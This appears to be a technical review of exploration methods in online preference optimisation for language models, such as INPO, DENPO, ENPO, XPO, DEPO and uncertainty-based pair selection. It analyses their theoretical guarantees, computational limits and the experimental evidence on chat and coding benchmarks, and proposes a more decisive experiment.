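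Xiong and colleagues suggest lowering the KL weight in stages. Eleven stages would raise the acceptance rate to about 40% in each. However, every stage needs a model that can already sample from the previous stage's distribution, so the developer needs fewer samples but more training. The usual alternative is to train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that Xiong and colleagues describe as unstable and sensitive to its settings. PPO also often needs a reward model, a value network and a copy of the reference model in memory, each potentially as large as the model in training.

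General preferences have no closed form to start from. With 10^500 possible responses, the table of win probabilities for a single prompt has 10^1000 entries, so the learner has to approach the equilibrium through a full training run inside every round. Ye and colleagues do this with self-play IPO (identity preference optimisation). The model samples pairs of its own responses, the fitted preference model votes on them, and training minimises the average of

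(log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2β))².

This is the INPO loss with a step size of 1/β, except that the pairs come from the model as it changes. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that the equilibrium is the unique solution. The proof supports the choice of loss, but it doesn't bound the number of training steps needed or guarantee that a neural network reaches the equilibrium. If a developer minimised the loss completely before drawing new pairs, each pass would be one step of the repeated substitution described earlier, which can cycle forever when β is small.

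The practical version departs further from the theory. Ye and colleagues found that the loss usually failed to converge, so they divided each log-probability by the length of the response. If every response had 200 tokens, this would be equivalent to dividing β by 200, so their β of 0.1 would act like 0.0005. When lengths differ, the solution is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. They ran this training three times, once per round, starting from the initial model each time, whereas their theorem would require 200 exact solutions if the eluder coefficient were 100.

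### Why neural networks have no formula for uncertainty

The earlier formula for a pair's uncertainty relies on the reward being linear. If the weights of two candidate rewards differ by u, the candidates disagree by u·v on a new pair with feature difference v, and their accumulated disagreement on past pairs is √(uᵀVu), including the small constant λ. The uncertainty is the largest possible ratio of the new disagreement to the accumulated one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this maximum is √(vᵀV⁻¹v), attained at u = V⁻¹v. Inverting V is therefore enough to find the maximum over all candidates.

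A neural network's predictions don't change in proportion to its weights, so no single matrix V describes how much each pair of candidates disagreed in the past. A developer could treat the network as linear near its current weights, but with 8 billion weights, V would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would change as training changed the weights. If the developer uses only the last layer, with 4,096 features, V has about 17 million entries and is easy to invert, but the formula then holds only if new votes never change the features.

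Without a formula, the method of Ye and colleagues requires a search for a rival preference model for every enhancer the learner considers. The rival must fit past votes well and differ as much as possible from the current fit on the new comparison. If a developer updated the enhancer in 1,000 steps and retrained the rival after each step, one round would take 1,000 training runs. Updating both together would take less computation, but errors in the rival weaken the guarantee much more than errors in the enhancer. An enhancer that reaches only half of the maximum uncertainty doubles the bound on the main agent's error. But if the search misses a rival that differs from the current fit, the learner treats an uncertain comparison as certain, and the proof no longer provides any guarantee.

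Wu and colleagues considered the enhancer too computationally heavy even for their simulation with six actions. The difficulty probably comes from maximising over whole policies. The enhancer's score averages over prompts before taking the absolute value, so the choices for different prompts affect one another. Six actions are too few to explain the difficulty, and a 125 × 125 matrix would be enough to measure the uncertainty of any one pair, because their linear preference model has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 weights.

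Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem and point to ensembles as a substitute. A developer might train five reward models independently and use the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty estimate. But the theorem requires a maximum over every plausible reward model, and five is a small sample. If one in ten plausible models scored a response differently from the rest, five random draws would miss all such models 59% of the time. Real ensembles may do worse, because models trained from the same pretrained starting point on the same preference data are likely to share mistakes.

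*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) takes a related approach, using an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input so that one network can produce many plausible predictions. The learner then picks the responses that maximise a measure of information gain. The regret theorems in the table don't cover this network either.

These substitutes also need to distinguish the learner's ignorance, which more votes can reduce, from noise in the votes themselves. If judges have split evenly over a pair in 10,000 votes, the next vote is unpredictable but gives the learner almost no information. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), most current methods fail to separate the two cleanly at the scale of language models. A learner that confuses them could keep requesting votes on tied pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward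 model and finds that the best one varies from case to case. It assesses the uncertainty estimates outside a training loop, so it doesn't show which model would explore best.

### Searching over every possible response

BENPO needs to find the most uncertain response to each prompt among all the token sequences the model could write, but even a perfect uncertainty formula only scores a response the learner already has. Building the response one token at a time doesn't solve this, because the formula scores complete responses and the best opening words depend on what follows. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) make the same objection to the methods of Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They say these methods require enumerating an exponentially large set of responses.

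Developers usually replace this search with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the learner keeps one. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the main agent writes four responses, and the enhancer's response is the winner of a tournament among them. The enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for n = 4, so the enhancer stays close to the main agent, as it does under the theoretical constraint.

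However, best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely, whatever rule picks the winner. In the three-response instance where INPO stalls, four samples at β = 0.01 would almost certainly all be the common response b. The tournament would then compare b with itself, and the learner could stall as INPO does. Best-of-n sampling therefore lacks the property that kept exp(1/β) out of the original guarantee.

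Some teams vary the model instead. Xiong and colleagues report that the Claude team compared responses from different stages of training, and that the LLaMA 2 team also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Both methods add variety with almost no extra computation, but neither uses information about which comparisons are still uncertain given the votes.

### ENPO's search over two policies

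ENPO uses neither the equilibrium solver nor the preference model. Its policy update minimises a squared loss that imitates mirror descent, plus a term that raises the likelihood of the learner's own recent responses. This term keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so exploration has to come from a separate explorer policy, which supplies one response in each new pair.

Finding the explorer is a double maximisation. The learner looks for an explorer π̃ and a rival policy π that together maximise

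(average of log(π_t/π) on recent responses − average of log(π_t/π) on responses from π̃)² / (λ + accumulated disagreement on past pairs).

The ratio is large when π_t and the rival disagree on responses from π̃ but not on past pairs. It resembles the enhancer's ratio, with rival policies in place of rival preference models. The learner chooses both π̃ and the rival to increase the ratio, so small gradient steps can't cycle as they can in a game, but they can stop at a local maximum. The learner also has to draw new samples whenever π̃ changes. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best pair, but checking every pair in a finite class of a million policies would take 10¹² evaluations.

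ENPO also needs more votes because it has no preference model. Whenever its policy changes, the learner needs the win rate of every stored response against the new policy. A preference model could predict those win rates, but ENPO estimates them from the judge's votes. By round t it has stored about t² responses and collects t votes on each, which gives the t³ votes per round.

For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simpler version called DENPO. It takes a few gradient steps on the policy loss and replaces the double maximisation with a surrogate that approximates the adversarial opponent. Each round takes about as much compute as a round of ordinary iterative training on the preference game. The √T theorem assumes exact solutions to both of ENPO's optimisation problems, so it doesn't apply to DENPO.

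### When base-model coverage is necessary

Some of these searches may be impossible to speed up. Xie and colleagues describe optimism over a whole class of models as classically intractable in reinforcement learning, citing Dann and colleagues (2018) and two later papers. Foster and colleagues cite the same work when they say that exploration techniques, in their most general form, have no efficient implementation. Exploration with a language model has more structure than the general problem, though, because each token leads to a known next state and pretraining has already made many sensible responses likely.

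Foster and colleagues studied how much that starting point helps. Their learner can reach responses only by sampling from a model. They count the reward observations it needs separately from the samples it draws, and say that their main algorithms extend readily to votes. The policies have the form π_ref exp(θ·φ/β)/Z with d features. The important quantity is the coverage coefficient C*, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability π*(y|x) to the reference policy's π_ref(y|x). C* measures how well the actual reference policy covers the optimal one, whereas coverability allows an ideal sampling distribution. If the optimal policy nearly always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C* is about 100.

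Their first theorem says that good coverage is necessary for efficient computation, even though it isn't necessary for learning from few observations. With rewards in a range of 1, any algorithm must either observe rewards for at least one eighth as many responses as exist, or draw at least the order of

min(C*, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2))

samples. This holds even if the learner can sample freely from every policy in the class. The proof hides one good response that the reference rarely gives. The learner can keep sampling from the reference until that response appears, or it can guess at θ until some policy happens to favour it, which takes exponentially many guesses when d is large.

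The last term limits what the theorem implies for real models. With d = 4,096, the minimum is largest at β = 1/16, where the bound is about 3,000 samples. At β = 0.01 the bound is about 1, which is trivial. The exponential bound applies in full only when d is at least 1/β³, which is a million features at β = 0.01. Smaller problems may still be hard, but the theorem doesn't show it.

### Moving the exponential cost from votes to samples

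Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose cost depends on C* in the way the lower bound requires:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs from the reference policy, but ask for rewards only when a pair's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The number of requests stays limited however many pairs the learner draws.
2. Fit the reward, then sample from its optimal policy by rejection sampling, treating the estimated reward difference as zero wherever the uncertainty is still high. This prevents the fitted reward from favouring responses that the learner knows nothing about, and keeps the number of samples per accepted response to about C*.
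3. Observe the reward, refit and repeat.

If rewards span a range of 1, the algorithm needs about N = d²/(β min(ε, β)) reward observations and C*N²/β² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 observations and C* × 10¹² samples. Even with C* = 100, it would need 10¹⁴ samples, more than any developer could draw. Foster and colleagues leave open whether these polynomial factors can be smaller. The finished policy also needs about C* samples from the reference model for each answer.

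C* can be as large as exp(1/β), so this method can still need exponentially many samples, though not exponentially many votes. As with the enhancer's search, needing fewer votes helps most when people judge the responses. If another language model is the judge, a vote may take about as much compute as a sample, and much of the advantage disappears.

### Why a better loss may not help

Xie and colleagues left open whether a learner could minimise XPO's non-convex loss efficiently. Foster and colleagues proved that no learner can do so in general, even when the policies are linear in known features. Their theorem covers every "proper" algorithm, meaning one that samples each response it sends to the judge directly from some policy in the class. This includes any method that picks its next policy by minimising a loss. No proper algorithm can combine a number of observations polynomial in d and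 1/β with a running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The result assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

The proof turns a logic problem into a learning problem. Each response stands for a clause in a formula, and the hidden weights θ stand for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A policy almost always gives an uninformative null response unless its weights satisfy a large share of the clauses. To find an informative policy, the learner must therefore come close to solving the formula. The guarantee for greedy sampling is consistent with this result because it allows exponentially many votes.

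This is a worst case built around a difficult formula, so it doesn't show that XPO will fail on a real model, but it is a reason to explore when sampling as well as through the loss. The theorem doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because that algorithm draws many responses before choosing which to send to the judge. Best-of-n sampling already works this way, and the main change would be to select by uncertainty instead of by expected wins.

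Foster and colleagues also show that choosing partial responses can take much less computation than choosing complete ones. The bound for their multi-turn algorithm depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token, given the text before it. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, that ratio is 2, while C* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The guarantee requires the optimal policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which doesn't follow from a linear reward for complete responses. The other factors in the bound are much worse than SpannerSampling's, and they present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

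## What experiments with language models show

Nobody can run most of the exact searches these theorems require on a language model, so researchers use approximations. They train a model for a few rounds and score it on chat benchmarks, without measuring regret. These experiments can show that a method produces a better model, but the improvement may not come from exploration. The papers on greedy sampling report only small simulations, but the passive baselines in the experiments below, online DPO and INPO, are close to greedy learners.

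Most of the scores come from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a stronger model. The score is the percentage of wins, usually adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.

### How DENPO replaces the explorer

The most recent experiment, from June 2026, tests DENPO, the simplified version of ENPO that Nan and colleagues designed for language models. ENPO searches for an explorer whose responses divide the current policy from some rival that agrees with it on past pairs. DENPO simplifies this search in three steps:

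1. A KL penalty replaces the measure of disagreement on past pairs.
2. The previous policy, π_{t−1}, becomes the rival, so the learner doesn't have to search for one.
3. Another KL penalty, with weight b, keeps the explorer near the previous policy.

The best explorer then has a closed form:

π̃ ∝ π_{t−1} (π_t/π_{t−1})^(1/b).

With b = 1, the explorer is the current policy. With b = ½, it exaggerates whatever the last update changed, so a response whose probability doubled becomes four times as likely as it was before the update, apart from normalisation. To train the explorer without votes, DENPO takes pairs of responses it already has, treats the one whose log-probability rose more as the winner, and minimises a DPO loss.

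The rule makes some sense, because the learner may have little direct evidence about a response it has only just promoted. But the rule no longer depends on what past votes have settled. In the three-response instance where INPO stalls, DENPO's first pairs would almost certainly contain two copies of the common response. Neither the learner nor the explorer could learn anything from these pairs, so DENPO would probably stall too.

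### Exploration or stability

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each run three times. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, judged by gpt-4o-mini, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A smaller 1/η means a larger step.

| 1/η | β | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
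| 0.0075 (default) | 0.0025 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 46.3 | 57.6 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.0009375 | 0.000625 | 30.2 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

The base model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval and 36.4 on Arena-Hard, and XPO scored 47.1 and 45.3.

DENPO's best AlpacaEval score is 4.6 points above INPO's. Repeated runs varied by about 1 point for DENPO and 0.4 for INPO, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead is 2.1 points with gpt-4-turbo as the judge, and only 0.05 points on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored out of 10.

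At the default step size, though, INPO is slightly ahead. DENPO's large lead appears only at settings where INPO gets worse, so it may come from stability rather than exploration. When Nan and colleagues doubled the step size and kept β fixed, neither AlpacaEval score changed by more than the variation between runs. The large gap appeared only when they also lowered β.

Passive INPO beats XPO, which explores deliberately, by 6.6 points. But the two methods optimise different objectives, and half of XPO's responses came from the reference policy, so the gap is weak evidence about whether exploration helps or hurts performance.

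DENPO also uses votes differently from INPO. INPO sets the same target gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser in every pair, η/2, which is 533 at the largest step size. DENPO compares each of its two candidates with four responses from the current policy and sets the target gap according to the difference between the candidates' win rates. If both candidates win three comparisons out of four, the target is zero. With unlimited votes the two losses lead to the same policy, but with few votes INPO makes large changes based on pairs that are nearly tied. INPO discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

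DENPO's loss also has ENPO's extra term for the learner's recent responses, which limits each update. Either this term or the explorer could explain why DENPO tolerates large steps. None of the reported runs removes only the explorer.

One result does suggest that the explorer helps. DENPO trailed INPO on AlpacaEval after the first round, when the explorer was still the reference policy. It moved ahead in the second round, the first to use a trained explorer.

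Extra computation doesn't seem to explain DENPO's lead. A round of DENPO took 15.9 GPU-hours and a round of INPO took 7.2, because DENPO trains two policies. Nan and colleagues therefore continued one INPO run to six rounds, for a total of 45.9 GPU-hours compared with DENPO's 47.9. INPO's AlpacaEval score peaked at 54.0 and fell to 45.6 by the last round, while DENPO reached 57.9. DENPO also used fewer votes per prompt in each round, eight instead of ten.

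The judge in training was a reward model, so the experiment didn't test the cyclic preferences that motivate the game in the first place.

### A fix for collapse that involves no exploration

INPO is not the only method that gets worse with further training. The Google DeepMind team behind *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026) found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team's own method changes a response's likelihood in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this response beats the other one in its pair. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant:

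p − ½ + ε.

This "affirmative nudge" slightly favours every response the learner has just produced. It helped a learner that picked its comparisons at random, so the benefit didn't depend on deliberate exploration. DENPO's additional term has nearly the same effect on recent responses, so stability is a more likely explanation for much of DENPO's lead. Running INPO with that term but no explorer could test this.

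### Choosing the most uncertain pair

The DeepMind experiment also contains the cleanest comparison between deliberate and passive choice of votes. The learner was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the votes. Training used up to 200,000 prompts, with one vote on each, and ran as follows:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the learner samples 16 responses from its current policy.
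2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the win probability for each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The judge votes on the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. The learner updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy, then moves on to the next 64 prompts.

All the networks take the same internal representation of the response as input. Each one adds a trained part to a fixed random part. Training can compensate for the random parts where there are many votes, so the predictions converge there but stay apart where votes are scarce. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, far less than separate reward models would.

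This measure can distinguish ignorance from noise in the votes. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero, but if half predict 10% and the other half 90%, it is 0.16.

On a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment, the least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most uncertain was "positive" and "Neutral." A learner that picks pairs at random will sometimes use a vote on a pair like the first and learn little from it. Real models can therefore produce comparisons close to the uninformative ones in the lower bounds, even though the two strings differ.

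The passive control draws the same 16 responses and sends a random pair to the judge. The networks on top of its reward model are slightly simpler, but the team found that the more complex version didn't help the other learners. The team reports that choosing pairs by uncertainty gave a large improvement, but doesn't say how many votes it saves over choosing them at random.

The headline result uses a different baseline, an offline learner trained on 200,000 votes on responses from the starting model. The exploring learner matched it with fewer than 20,000 votes. This tenfold reduction combines the benefits of updating the policy during data collection and choosing better pairs.

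The team also projects that the exploring learner with a million votes would match an offline learner with a billion, a thousandfold saving. The projection uses a curve fitted to each learner's results, in which the chance of losing to the starting model falls as a power of the number of votes. A billion votes is 5,000 times as many as the offline learner had in the experiment. The two savings together imply that the exploring learner's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline learner's. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected saving would be about 230-fold, so the thousandfold figure is a rough guess.

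The same simulated judge provided the training votes and the final scores, although on different prompts. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a learner can improve its scores from that judge, which isn't quite the same as how much people would like its answers. The experiment's KL penalty keeps the learner near a moving average of its past policies, whereas the penalty in the theorems keeps it near a fixed reference policy.

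Like best-of-n sampling, this search can't find responses that the model almost never produces. Even a response with a 1% chance of being produced in each sample has only about a 15% chance of appearing among the 16 samples.

An earlier experiment has the same problem with its baseline. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for three rounds and raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.6 to 17.7, compared with 9.4 for the best offline method. They didn't compare it with a passive online learner, so the result shows that their whole online procedure beat offline training, but not that their enhancer contributed anything.

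### Bonuses in the training loss

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with online DPO using the same base model, judge and method of sampling pairs. After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 36.1. XPO reached 38.2, and POPO, which uses the win-rate bonus of Chen and colleagues, reached 40.1. Online DPO is a much better control than an offline baseline, because the main difference between the runs is the bonus.

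However, the uncertainty estimate in DEPO's bonus probably had little effect on training. For each stored pair, the practical bonus is

σ(β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + u),

where y′ is the second response and u is the pair's uncertainty. The value of u doesn't depend on the policy in training, so it matters only because it changes the slope of the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues scaled u to be about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2% or so. What remains is a term that raises the likelihood of y′ whether or not the pair is uncertain. Since y′ came from the learner's own policy, this again resembles the affirmative nudge. XPO's term lowers the likelihood of sampled responses, yet both methods beat online DPO.

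Some of the supporting measurements are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cut the bonus weight to a tenth of its default, which should bring the results closer to those of online DPO. On prompts like those in training, however, the average reward was −3.89, well below online DPO's −2.36. They also report that DEPO's comparisons cover more directions in feature space, which would be direct evidence of exploration, but the figures are inconsistent. For online DPO, ten of the 512 directions account for 69% of the variation. By the paper's formula, the effective number of dimensions could then be at most 21, or 4% of the total, but the paper reports 73%.

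Their test on programming problems comes closer to the case that theorists worry about. The judge ran two programs and preferred the one that passed more test cases. The figures are the percentages of problems that each model solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Online DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
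| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO's lead over online DPO is 4.9 points on easy problems and 1 point on hard ones. If it helped mainly by finding rare solutions, one would expect a smaller lead on the easy problems, which the model already solves more than half the time, than on the hard ones. These figures are averages, though, and some of the easy problems may still have been very hard for this model.

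Bai and colleagues also used online DPO as a baseline for COPO, the method that favours rarely seen responses. On Zephyr-7B, COPO scored 26.9 after three rounds, compared with 22.2 for online DPO and 24.3 for SELM. The scores were closer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where COPO scored 35.5, online DPO 33.2 and SELM 34.7. COPO's lead over SELM there is less than a point, while sampling 805 prompts can shift a score near 35% by about 1.7 points. Without the length adjustment, SELM was ahead by 1.8 points.

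In each round of this experiment, the learner generated one response per prompt, and the judge ranked it together with two responses from a fixed dataset. The learner then trained on the best and worst of the three, so many of its training pairs may have contained no new response.

### Leads that appear too early

The timing of a method's lead helps to show whether exploration caused it. In these comparisons, both methods collect their first votes on responses from the starting model, so a bonus in the first update can only change what the learner samples from the second round onwards. A lead that comes from better data should therefore be small or absent after the first round and grow later.

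| Comparison | Measure | Lead after round 1 | Lead after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENPO over INPO | AlpacaEval 2 | negative | 4.6 |
| XPO over online DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| DEPO over online DPO | Wins against the base model | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| COPO over online DPO, Zephyr | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| COPO over online DPO, Llama-3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

COPO's lead was largest after one round and shrank later. Its bonus may improve the model directly, or the baseline may have had less suitable settings, but better data can't explain a lead that appears so early. The same applies to DEPO on this measure, where the lead is small and both methods win more than 90% of comparisons by the end.

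DENPO and XPO both show the pattern expected from exploration, a small loss at first and a gain later. For XPO, the evidence is the original 2024 proof of concept, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with the exploration term switched off in the last. XPO finished with a score of 29.4, compared with 27.3 for online DPO. But XPO's designers warned that repeating a run with a different random seed can change a score by three or four points, which is more than XPO's 2.1-point lead.

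Zhang and colleagues later found nearly the same lead for XPO, 2.1 points, in their own runs from the same base model, which makes it more plausible that the effect is real. But both methods scored about nine points higher than in the original experiment, probably in part because training used a different judge. Scores from different papers are therefore of little use for ranking methods that differ by only a few points.

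The XPO experiment also included a model that other researchers had trained from the same base by pairing the best and worst of eight responses, with no exploration term. Its training used four times as many responses as XPO's. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 against 29.4) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1 against 27.2). Drawing more samples is a simple alternative to an exploration bonus, so a fair test of the bonus has to include a passive learner that draws more samples.

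### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A better test would start with a learner that already trains stably, such as INPO with DENPO's additional term and its way of using votes. Some runs would choose comparisons passively and others would use the explorer, with the same number of votes, step size, β and total computation. The passive learner could use the explorer's share of that computation for more samples or more training steps, whichever works better. Researchers would also need to vary β and the step size separately.

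Problems with checkable answers, grouped by how often the starting model solves them, would be better for this test than chat prompts. Chat prompts are a poor choice because good answers to them are usually common. Suppose a passive learner draws eight responses per problem in each of three rounds and doesn't improve between rounds. The table shows how likely it is to produce at least one correct answer to a problem.

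| Starting success rate | Chance of a correct answer in 24 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |

An exploration method that finds rare answers should have its clearest advantage on problems the model rarely solves at first, while one that mainly stabilises training should also help on problems the model often solves. With about 750 problems per group for each method, researchers could usually distinguish a final success rate of 3% from one of 6%. They should also count the problems for which at least one response sent to the judge was correct, because a higher final score alone doesn't show that the learner discovered anything.

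Testing the preference game would require a different judge, such as several simulated groups of voters whose conflicting rankings produce known cycles in the combined votes. Researchers could then train an opponent against each finished policy to estimate its duality gap.
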